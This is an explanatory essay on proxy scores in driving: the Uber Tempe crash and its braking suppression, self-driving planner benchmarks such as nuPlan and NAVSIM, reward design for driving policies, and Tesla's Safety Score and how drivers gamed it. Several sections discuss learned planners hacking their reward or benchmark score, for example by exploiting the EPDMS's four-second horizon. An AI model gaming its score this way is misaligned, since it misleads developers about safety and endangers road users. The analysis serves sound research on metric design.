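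The car lost a little speed near the end because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The system detected Herzberg early but took 4.4 seconds to predict a collision. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

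### Action suppression

Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert her when the pause began.

If the danger remained after a second, the system checked whether braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

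These rules left very little room for hard braking. The pause began only when stopping in time already required harder braking than the limits allowed, and after another second of travel the car would need to brake even harder. The system could then brake hard only if the obstacle had moved or the first estimate had been wrong. Otherwise, it would respond gently, even in a real emergency.

At 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, the car travelled about 19 metres during the pause. It was only about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began.

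Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers", according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The NTSB's preliminary findings in May 2018 gave a similar reason. *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Urbanism Next's summary of those findings, says the system did not perform emergency braking under computer control, to avoid erratic behaviour. KQED reported at the time that the system had no function for alerting the driver, but the final data include an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

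Fortune (2018) applied the same explanation to a different system, the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber also disabled whenever its own software was driving. The NTSB's final report gives other reasons for disabling it. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between competing commands. The disabled Volvo brake is therefore poor evidence of a preference for smoothness.

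### How the figures can favour suppression

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test fleet drives 1,000 miles and its software raises ten emergency alarms each day. One alarm in 1,000 is real, so a real one comes about every 100 days. If the car does not brake, the operator prevents a crash in nine out of ten real emergencies.

A fleet that brakes at every alarm makes ten harsh stops per 1,000 miles. If engineers suppress this braking completely, the rate drops to zero the next day. After a month, the fleet has avoided about 300 harsh stops, and the chance that suppression has caused a crash is only about 3 per cent. An engineer comparing monthly reports with and without suppression would almost certainly prefer suppression.

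Over 1,000 days, the fleet avoids 10,000 harsh stops and has one additional crash. Ten of those stops were necessary, but avoiding them improves the smoothness figure just as avoiding the other 9,990 does. The figure does not include the crash.

### The Board's findings

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that three failings by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had contributed:

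- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators;
- a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails.

The Board attributed all three to the group's inadequate safety culture. It named two further contributing factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

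The operator's phone was streaming a television show during the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

Uber had made the operator its main safeguard without checking that she was watching the road. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

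### How much the trade-off explains

Several changes might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The first two estimates below are rough calculations from the recorded speeds and don't include any delay in the brakes.

| Change | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, and hard braking allowed even if it could not prevent the crash | Impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 | Uber's braking limits at the time |
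| The same, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | Impact at about 22 or 23 mph | The limit Uber adopted later |
| Volvo's emergency brake left on | No collision in 17 of 20 variations, under 10 mph in the others | Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors |
| Uber's software of September 2018 | Braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, no collision | Uber's simulation |
| An attentive operator | Crash probably avoided or less severe | The NTSB's analysis |

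The first result is surprisingly small because the jerk limit restricted how abruptly the car could brake. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. The jerk limit therefore mattered as well as the pause. With neither restriction, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but she might have survived. The late prediction and the inattentive operator better explain the collision itself.

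The companies' simulations deserve some caution because both companies had an interest in the results. But NTSB investigators cite a closed-course test by the British firm Thatcham Research, in which a standard XC90 avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

It is also unclear how far Uber wanted smoothness for its own sake. It had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so their comfort was not an immediate concern. Matousek and Bort reported a different motive in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, published by Business Insider. According to employees and documents, Uber switched off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April 2018. Business Insider also reported that insiders blamed chaos inside the organisation.

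The commentary *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* describes an order to allow no more than one incident per demonstration, such as braking for "a ghost", because, it says, viewers forgive one such mistake but not three. This incident count would be a clear proxy for the quality of the software. Suppressing the braking would lower the count without improving the software, which is causal failure. However, these accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and the NTSB gives only Uber's explanation about false alarms.

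None of these sources gives the rate of harsh braking before and after the engineers introduced the pause, so the improvement in the proxy is an inference from the design. One death is also too little evidence to estimate how much the pause raised the overall risk, although the NTSB concluded that ruling out hard braking in unavoidable crashes made testing more dangerous.

Suppression may have affected the operator too. The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at noticing the failures of systems that rarely failed. Frequent needless braking gives an operator a reason to keep watching, and suppressing it may make the car seem more reliable than it is. The NTSB did not test whether this happened at Uber.

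### The danger of braking for nothing

Uber's concern about false alarms was about safety as well as comfort, because a driver close behind may not be able to stop. In the invented fleet, if one false stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end collision, braking at every alarm would cause about ten such collisions in 1,000 days. Suppressing the braking would prevent them but allow one crash that an emergency stop might have avoided. The choice would depend on how badly each kind of crash injured people, which a count of harsh stops does not measure.

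Uber's records offer some support for the concern. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But the NTSB does not report how many of the test cars had braked, or whether they had a good reason to. Drivers also run into cars waiting at red lights. The figure cannot establish that phantom braking was responsible without the causes of these collisions, or a comparison with human-driven cars over the same distance.

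The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected more strongly to combining the pause with a design that prevented hard braking once a crash was unavoidable, while relying on one poorly supervised operator.

Uber later shortened the pause in stages, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. It also allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. This suggests that the earlier restrictions were not essential, but Uber had improved other parts of the software too, and it was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. False alarms might still have been a problem at 45 mph.

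### Comfort limits built into the controls

A learned driving policy can fail in the opposite direction, by braking and steering too violently. Rothenhäusler and colleagues studied driving policies trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Without limits on acceleration and jerk, the policies avoided collisions through last-second manoeuvres that no human driver would choose. The worst jerk was about 46 times the limit for aggressive human driving, so a low collision rate partly reflects which manoeuvres the simulator allows.

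Their remedy, a comfort-bounded action space, restricts the policy to actions that keep the car's acceleration and jerk within set limits, both forwards and sideways. Every tenth of a second, the program calculates which combinations of acceleration and steering meet those limits, then spreads the policy's 91 possible actions across a region inside them. A simpler method keeps a fixed list of actions and replaces any that exceed the limits with the nearest permitted value, but at high speed many of them then become the same action, and the policy loses fine control.

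| Limits | Cars that reached their goal | Cars that collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% |
| Aggressive human driving | 96.89% | 1.65% |
| Normal comfort | 92.73% | 2.27% |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the effect of the aggressive limits as small, because the limits reduced the share of cars that reached their goal by less than two percentage points. But the collision rate more than tripled. Some of that increase reflects the loss of an unrealistic advantage, since the unrestricted cars could move in ways no passenger would accept. The increase from the aggressive to the normal limits is harder to explain this way, because human drivers do use the manoeuvres that the normal limits forbid.

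Neither set of limits allows full emergency braking. Both are well below what a car can physically do, and the policy cannot exceed them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues reply that the aggressive limits cover the range a human would use and that a developer can choose looser ones. But observed driving may include few true emergency stops, so limits based on it could exclude the hard braking those stops require.

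The alternative is to subtract a penalty for harsh driving from the reward. Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that a policy will then make a harsh manoeuvre whenever avoiding a collision outweighs the penalty. A designer would want this in emergency braking, provided the hazard is real. Their experiment cannot show how often the hazard would be real, because a two-dimensional simulation has no cameras or radar to produce false alarms like those that worried Uber.

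A developer could also limit the learned policy and keep a separate emergency brake outside those limits. Uber did something similar after the crash. It changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo to decide which system should take priority, and left the Volvo's emergency brake on while Uber's own software drove.

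## Scores used to train and compare self-driving planners

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go next. It takes camera images or a processed description of the scene and produces a trajectory, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Researchers compare planners by a score averaged over hundreds or thousands of scenes, and many now train planners on the same score. The score is a proxy for the goal of safe and useful driving on real roads.

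### Two ways to test a planner

In open-loop evaluation, the planner receives a recording of a human drive and forecasts the car's path. The tester measures how far the forecast lies from the path the human drove. The forecast doesn't affect the recording, so the next forecast starts from the human's position again. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator carries out the planner's trajectory, and the planner's next input depends on where that trajectory took the car. The tester can then count collisions and measure progress.

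A planner can stay close to the human driver's path on average and still crash. Suppose a human driver moves 1.5 metres sideways to pass an open car door and then returns to the lane. The tester compares the planner's positions with the driver's at 16 points over eight seconds, two of them beside the door. A planner that drives straight on is off by 1.5 metres at those two points and matches the driver exactly at the other 14. Its average error is under 0.2 metres, but it hits the door. A second planner spends all eight seconds in the next lane, 3.5 metres away. It hits nothing, but its average error is over 3 metres, so it gets a much worse open-loop result.

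Open-loop tests also miss errors that build up. In a closed-loop test, a planner that drifts 10 centimetres towards the kerb every second is half a metre off course after five seconds. In an open-loop test, the drift never accumulates because each new forecast starts from the human driver's position.

### Rankings that disagree

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. nuPlan has one open-loop score and two closed-loop scores, all from 0 to 100. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one closed-loop test and react to the planner's car in the second, where the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls them. IDM also controlled most of the cars in the on-ramp simulations.

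| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, using only the lane's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, with a choice among 15 simulated options | 42 | 93 | 92 |
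| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned ending | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The planner with the best open-loop score had no information about other vehicles. Dauner and colleagues also found that cutting the IDM planner's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score, in traffic that reacted to it, from 77 to 54.

PDM-Hybrid is an unusually clear example of causal failure. The simulated car uses only the first two seconds of each trajectory, so Dauner and colleagues took those seconds unchanged from PDM-Closed and used a learned model to adjust only the rest. The open-loop score doubled, but the car drove exactly as it did with PDM-Closed. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked 25 teams by the average of the three scores. Dauner and colleagues were open about this and advised against using open-loop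 metrics as the main measure of a planner.

The closed-loop scores also have flaws. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage in traffic that follows a similar model, although it also beat PlanCNN by three points in recorded traffic. PDM-Closed chooses among its options with a formula much like the closed-loop score. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human driver's trajectory in reactive traffic, it scored only 80, partly because the simulated controls sometimes drifted off the path, so PDM-Closed's score of 92 doesn't mean that it drives better than a person.

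Benchmarks have since moved away from distance-based scores. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the predictive driver model score (PDMS), which simulates a four-second plan and checks it for collisions, progress and comfort. PDMS correlated better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's open-loop score did. But the planner still gets no feedback and the traffic does not react, so the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with better metrics.

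*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which adds a second stage. Before any test, a program renders camera images from places the car might have reached after four seconds. The planner plans again from each place, and the places closest to where its first plan ended count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Other benchmarks, such as Bench2Drive, are fully closed-loop.

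### The terms of the EPDMS

The second version of NAVSIM scores each plan with the extended predictive driver model score, or EPDMS. Five of its nine terms form a weighted average, and the other four multiply that average.

| Term | Role | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | Multiplies (0, ½ or 1) | The car causes no collision |
| Drivable area | Multiplies (0 or 1) | The car stays on the road surface |
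| Driving direction | Multiplies (0, ½ or 1) | The car does not drive against the traffic |
| Traffic lights | Multiplies (0 or 1) | The car obeys signals |
| Progress | Weight 5 (0 to 1) | Distance covered, relative to PDM-Closed |
| Time to collision | Weight 5 (0 or 1) | The car keeps a safe margin in time |
| Lane keeping | Weight 2 (0 or 1) | The car does not stay far from the lane's centre for long |
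| History comfort | Weight 2 (0 or 1) | The plan follows smoothly from the car's recent motion |
| Extended comfort | Weight 2 (0 or 1) | Successive plans have similar acceleration and jerk |

The weights add up to 16. A plan that breaks no rule, makes 80 per cent of the reference progress and passes everything else scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16, or about 0.94. The same plan scores 0.81 if it fails extended comfort and zero if it runs a red light. Harsh braking can remove at most a quarter of the points, while a collision can reduce the score to zero, so the formula favours braking hard to avoid a collision, unlike the limits in Uber's test car.

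The benchmark ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene, for instance by briefly using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide real failures, since people also drive badly.

Progress is measured relative to PDM-Closed, so PDM-Closed scores 100 on progress by construction. In March 2026 it also had the highest total score on Cao and colleagues' leaderboard, 56.6, just ahead of a learned planner at 54.5, although it has the advantage of being given the exact position of everything. Its extended comfort score was only 36 in the first stage and 30 in the second.

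### Training on the test score

In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), Li, Chang and colleagues trained a planner on the EPDMS instead of on examples of human driving. The planner chooses from 16,384 possible trajectories. A program calculates the score of every trajectory in every training scene, and training makes the planner more likely to choose the high-scoring ones. Li and colleagues also left out parts of the reward to see what each contributed. In these tests, "safety" means the four multiplying terms plus time to collision and lane keeping.

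| Terms in the training reward | No at-fault collision | Progress | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The rise from 72.0 to 85.3 is weak evidence that the full reward produces a better driver, because the test included terms that only the full-reward planner had trained on. Nearly all of the gain came from progress and comfort. The collision score fell slightly, from 98.6 to 97.8 out of 100, though this may be chance, since Li and colleagues report a repeat training run only for the total. The full reward may well produce the better driver even so, because the planner trained on safety alone was slow and jerky.

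A high EPDMS is informative for a planner that learned from human driving, because it was not trained to maximise that score. If a planner was trained on the EPDMS, a high score may reflect either good driving or reward hacking. For example, the EPDMS has no term for the speed limit, which nuPlan's closed-loop score includes, and each plan ends after four seconds. A planner could gain progress by speeding up towards a bend that it will reach in the fifth second. Testing the planner on new scenes would show whether it had memorised its training scenes, but would not rule out reward hacking, because the new scenes are scored with the same formula.

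Several planners from 2026 are trained on their test score or something close to it. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the PDMS for both evaluation and reward, and *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets its reward weights according to the importance of each term in the PDMS. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) re-tested a planner called Qwen-Drive, whose reward gives progress, time to collision and comfort weights of 6, 4 and 2, compared with 5, 5 and 2 in the PDMS. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's PDMS from 87.9 to 90.5, but the score alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from better driving.

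An independent check needs a test that played no part in training. Li and colleagues ran their planner on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with 345 scenarios, and argue that the results show it was not merely exploiting its reward. At all four levels of difficulty, it beat a similar planner trained on human driving, by 66.9 to 57.8 on the easy scenarios and 9.8 to 5.8 on the extreme ones. This is useful evidence, though HUGSIM's score reuses four of the reward's nine terms. The paper also gives two different overall scores for the planner, 28.9 in the text and 32.9 in the table.

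### An audit of published rewards

Many researchers write their own reward functions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and asked the papers' authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks, five of which gave countable results.

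| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints on how to drive, as well as outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Does a drive that ends in a crash halfway earn more than staying parked? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Does the reward demand safer driving than a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17? | No in 9 of 9 |
| Did the designers adjust the reward until the learned behaviour satisfied them? | Yes for all 8 whose authors described the process |
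| Does the paper fully describe the reward and the task? | Yes in 1 of 10 |

The other checks are for loopholes that a policy has learned to exploit, outcomes the reward omits, and outcomes the reward counts twice.

Hints in the reward about how to drive are proxies for good driving. One paper penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Another rewarded staying near the centre of the lane and reported that its cars took worse lines through bends as a result.

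Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, probably because designers who adjust a reward by trial and error notice and remove them. But that process fits the reward to one algorithm and to short trial runs. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer, which puts more optimisation pressure on the reward than the trials did.

The audit covers few papers and is now five years old. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator and describes a wide variety of reward designs. Lane deviation was still among the most common performance measures.

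### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

The comparison with a drunk teenager comes from a calculation that works for any reward with a crash penalty. Suppose a reward gives +1 per kilometre and −100 per crash, and staying parked earns zero. A 10 km trip earns 10 if it succeeds. If the car crashes halfway, it earns 5 − 100 = −95. Driving is worth the same as staying parked when the probability of success, p, satisfies

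10p − 95(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 95/105, or about 0.905, which means 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 95 km and the failed one covers 5 km, so the break-even point, which Knox and colleagues call the indifference point, is one crash per 100 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 101 km scores higher than one that stays parked.

This reward would pass the simpler check in the table, since a crash halfway earns less than staying parked. It fails only a check of how much crash risk it allows. With +1 per kilometre, the crash penalty must equal the number of kilometres people would require per crash. If they would accept one crash in 500,000 km, the penalty must be 500,000. The strictest reward in the audit broke even at a crash rate about 2,000 times the estimate for the drunk teenager. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where nobody expects real-world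 caution.

Small crash penalties have a practical purpose. A policy crashes constantly early in training, so under a realistic penalty its best option is to stand still, and it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

The same arithmetic applies to the EPDMS, where an extra 10 points of progress in every scene adds 5 × 0.1/16, or about 3 points, to the total. A collision lowers a good plan's score for that scene by about 90 points, to zero. The extra progress therefore offsets new collisions in about 3 scenes out of 100. The benchmark's designers choose difficult scenes, so this is not a crash rate for ordinary roads, but few people would accept that exchange in any set of scenes.

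### How well the scores predict driving

Researchers use these scores because the alternatives are slow or dangerous. Real-world tests put people at risk, and nobody can repeat them exactly. Closed-loop simulation can take hours per planner, and on Bench2Drive the same planner's score can vary by about 5 points from run to run. Cao and colleagues' two-stage test needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. A shared formula also lets research groups compare their planners if they all use it in the same way. *DriveFuture* (2026) has to report two versions of the EPDMS because earlier papers used older code. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting the EPDMS without the second stage. Li and colleagues left out that stage when they obtained their 85.3, and the same design scored 45.5 in the two-stage test.

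The newer scores predict closed-loop results. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues' two-stage score accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 70 per cent for a single-stage score. They left traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort out of the comparison because nuPlan's simulation does not support them. The learned planners they tested were of two kinds, PlanCNN and Urban Driver, which both learn to forecast human driving. The correlation may be weaker among planners trained on the score, just as speed and commute time stopped improving together once a policy maximised speed.

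*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Distance from the human path did not predict the closed-loop ranking of seven planners. The PDMS predicted the ranking of eight planners well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision term reached only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions.

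The clearest exception was a planner called SafeDrive, which had the best results for collisions, road keeping and time to collision. It came third on the PDMS but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises when a car is too slow or runs out of time. The lower rank may therefore reflect Bench2Drive's choice of penalties as much as a fault in the PDMS. The comparison included only eight planners, which also differ in their sensors and training data, so adding one or two more could change the correlations considerably.

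Cao and colleagues say they do not claim any correlation with the performance of real vehicles. Both studies compare one artificial test with another, so neither could reveal a weakness that the two tests share, such as leaving out a hazard that occurs on real roads.

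## Predicted crash risk as a score for drivers

Insurers also score human drivers, and in this case the driver is the one optimising the score. The company collects sensor data from many cars or phones and records which drivers crashed. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each recorded behaviour is associated with collisions. The company applies those estimates to each driver's data to predict a crash rate, which it uses to set a price or decide who gets access to something. Nearly one in five US drivers has enrolled in this kind of insurance, according to *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025).

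An insurer needs only an accurate prediction of crash risk to set a fair price. It can charge more for a car kept in an area with many accidents, even though moving house would not improve the owner's driving. But a score meant to reduce crashes must reward changes that make driving safer.

### Tesla's formula

The carmaker Tesla publishes the whole formula for its Safety Score, which it introduced in 2021. It also sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. The current version of the score, 3.0, predicts the number of collisions per million miles driven without FSD. Tesla's *Safety Score* page gives this predicted collision frequency (PCF), here with rounded figures, as

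PCF = 0.3278 × 1.2590^B × 1.0078^T × 1.0019^F × 1.1810^D × 1.0301^N × 1.0398^S × 1.0110^U

The definitions in the table come from Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, which describes version 2.2. One g is the acceleration of a falling object.

| Factor | Unit | Increase in PCF per unit |
|---|---|---|
| B, hard braking | Time slowing at over 0.3 g, as a percentage of time slowing at over 0.1 g | 25.9% |
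| T, aggressive turning | Time turning at over 0.4 g, as a percentage of time turning at over 0.2 g | 0.8% |
| F, unsafe following | Time less than 1 second behind the car ahead, as a percentage of time less than 3 seconds behind, at 50 mph or more | 0.2% |
| D, forced disengagement | 1 if the car switched off its assistance after three warnings to an inattentive driver, otherwise 0 | 18.1% |
| N, late-night driving | Time between 11 pm and 4 am, weighted by hour, as a percentage of driving time | 3.0% |
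| S, excessive speeding | Time above 85 mph, or over 20% faster than a nearby car ahead, as a percentage of driving time | 4.0% |
| U, unbuckled driving | Time above 10 mph without a seat belt, as a percentage of time above 10 mph | 1.1% |

A second formula converts the prediction to a scale from 0 to 100:

Safety Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × PCF

A driver with zero on every factor has a PCF of 0.328, or about one collision in three million miles, and scores 100. If 3 per cent of the driver's braking is hard, the prediction is multiplied by 1.259³, or almost exactly 2, and the score falls to 81.

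The formula uses hard braking as a share of all braking, so a driver can lower that share without braking hard any less. Suppose a driver brakes for 200 seconds in a day, 6 of them hard. An extra trip with 100 seconds of gentle braking cuts the share from 3 to 2 per cent and raises that day's score from 81 to 89, although the driver has done just as much hard braking and spent more time in traffic. According to Tesla's description of the policy, its insurance charges more for higher mileage, which removes some of the benefit of a pointless trip.

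### Predicting a crash and causing one

A risk factor is predictive if it helps forecast crashes, and causal if changing it changes the number of crashes. Hard braking is partly both. Ebert and colleagues say that it predicts crashes because it goes with other dangerous behaviour, such as tailgating, and because it can give the following driver too little time to stop. Research they cite found that unsafe drivers brake hard more than four times as often as safe ones.

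A tailgater can improve a score that penalizes hard braking by leaving a longer gap, which also reduces the danger. The tailgater can also improve it by keeping the short gap and braking more softly when the car in front slows, but this makes a collision more likely. Hard braking prevents harm in an emergency, and data on who crashes cannot show what would have happened if those drivers had braked less.

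The formula includes tailgating but gives it little weight. Version 2.2 capped the value for unsafe following at 63.2 per cent. A driver at that limit, with zero on everything else, scored 96. A driver who never followed too closely but did 2 per cent of their braking hard scored 88. Statistical models can produce such weights when two behaviours tend to occur together and one predicts collisions better. The weights may be right for forecasting, but they are a poor guide to what a driver should change.

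Traffic lights show the problem most clearly, because the formula has no term for them. A driver in 2021 who approached a junction at 45 mph as the light turned yellow could stop in six seconds, at about 0.34 g. If the driver braked gently for another 194 seconds that day, hard braking would be 3 per cent of the total braking time, and the first version of the formula would give the day a score of 93. A driver who went through the junction instead and braked gently for the rest of the day would score 100. Driving through might be the safer choice if the light had only just changed and another car was close behind, but the second driver would also score 100 after entering on red.

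Darkness and tiredness make driving late at night more dangerous, but the crash record for those hours also includes drunk drivers, so it overstates the risk that a sober nurse poses on the way home from work. Under version 2.2, an otherwise perfect driver who drove for an hour in a day scored 92 if six of those minutes fell between 3 and 4 am, and 98 if they fell between 11 pm and midnight.

Drivers can improve their score by cancelling a 3 am trip, which avoids whatever risk it carried, or by speeding to get home before the late-night penalty begins, which probably puts them in more danger. In a comment below Johnson's *Tesla Safety Score Update 2.0*, a Torque News article, a night-shift nurse described rushing home before 10 pm, when the penalty then began.

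### What drivers said they did in 2021

Tesla first used the score to decide who could have the test version of FSD. About 2,000 drivers already had the software, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, and Tesla then offered it to customers who kept a high score for a week. TinkerTry's *Enduring the Tesla Safety Score experience* (2021) reported that the wider release began on 11 October with 1,000 drivers who had a score of 100. If a driver covered the same distance each day and scored 93 on one day of the week and 100 on the others, the average would be 99, so a single hard stop could keep someone out of the first group.

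Evidence of how drivers responded is anecdotal. Vice quoted one who said he was raising his score by not braking for a cyclist who crossed against a red light, and by driving around the block a few times before going home. The extra laps make sense given how the formula measures braking, and drivers seeking access to the software, unlike those buying insurance, paid nothing extra for mileage. Failing to brake for the cyclist is both a causal and an adversarial failure, because a driver who wanted the software raised his score in a way that made nobody safer.

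Other drivers discussed coasting at stop signs and accelerating through yellow lights, according to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*. InsideEVs summarised the account of a driver named Brooks, who said he lost points for braking to avoid a crash. He then filmed a drive in which he lost no points for speeding, ignoring red lights and not signalling. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Safety Score system could result in unsafe driving* reported that the magazine Consumer Reports' own Tesla kept exceeding the hard-braking limit in its tests.

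Some owners thought the score made people drive better. CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) argued that most drivers brake too much because they follow too closely and don't look far enough ahead, and that the score was probably correcting this. Its writer conceded that someone could break the law to score higher, and proposed penalising red-light and stop-sign violations more than braking. Another CleanTechnica article, *Amplifying Anti-Tesla Conspiracy Theorists Isn’t A Good Look For Consumer Reports* (2021), objected that the magazine had used a tweet from an anonymous critic of Tesla.

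That objection is partly right, because a few posts cannot show how many drivers did these things, and some may have been jokes. The stories do show that drivers had worked out the loopholes within days, but not whether crashes rose or fell.

### The revisions

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the first formula "very much a beta calculation" and said its crash predictions would become more accurate. Tesla has since revised it several times. Better prediction would not by itself remove the incentive to drive through a yellow light, because a model can predict crashes accurately from factors that are dangerous for drivers to optimise.

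Version 2.0 of the score, which Tesla had released by May 2023, stopped counting hard braking while the car detected a yellow light. The exemption applies only to cars with newer computers, and it does not cover hard braking for a cyclist. Tesla says that bad weather, poor light or a blocked view can prevent the car from detecting the light.

Version 2.0 also made the late-night penalty depend on the hour. Johnson wrote that before the change, ten minutes of driving after 10 pm could cut a score from 99 to 59. Tesla added penalties for driving above 85 mph and for not wearing a seat belt, and version 2.1 moved the start of the late-night period to 11 pm. In version 2.2, from April 2025, Tesla dropped forward collision warnings from the formula and began comparing a driver's speed with that of the car ahead.

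Tesla has published the formulas for four of the versions, so the same driving can be scored under each. The third column is for driving in which 3 per cent of braking is hard and everything else is perfect.

| Version | Data behind it | Score with 3% hard braking | Miles driven with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 billion miles | 93 | Count towards the monthly average |
| 2.1 | 30 billion miles | 91 | Left out of the monthly average |
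| 2.2 | 22 billion miles | 80 | Left out of the monthly average |
| 3.0 | 26.5 billion miles | 81 | FSD miles score 100 for insurance |

The penalty for hard braking has therefore grown. This may be partly because the model puts more weight on braking now that collision warnings are gone, but Tesla doesn't explain the change. The proposed penalty for running red lights is still not among the seven factors.

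The first version of the score counted collision warnings per 1,000 miles. It ignored warnings given while Autosteer, Tesla's steering assistance, was on, but included Autosteer miles in the total. A driver with two warnings in 500 manual miles could therefore halve the rate by adding 500 miles on Autosteer. Version 2.1 closed this loophole by dividing by manual miles only.

Tesla also ignores what happens in the first five seconds after a driver takes over from the software, up from three in the first version, though forced disengagements still count. This is sensible, since a driver who has to take over in an emergency should not hesitate to brake.

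### When assisted miles score 100

Version 3.0 launched in April 2026 for new policies in six states, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026). Tesla still calculates a score for manual driving, but the premium now depends on an average in which every FSD mile scores 100. A driver who scores 80 by hand can raise the average to 90 by using FSD for half the distance, or to 98 by using it for 90 per cent, without any improvement in manual driving. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* also describes a discount of up to 10 per cent on certain coverages.

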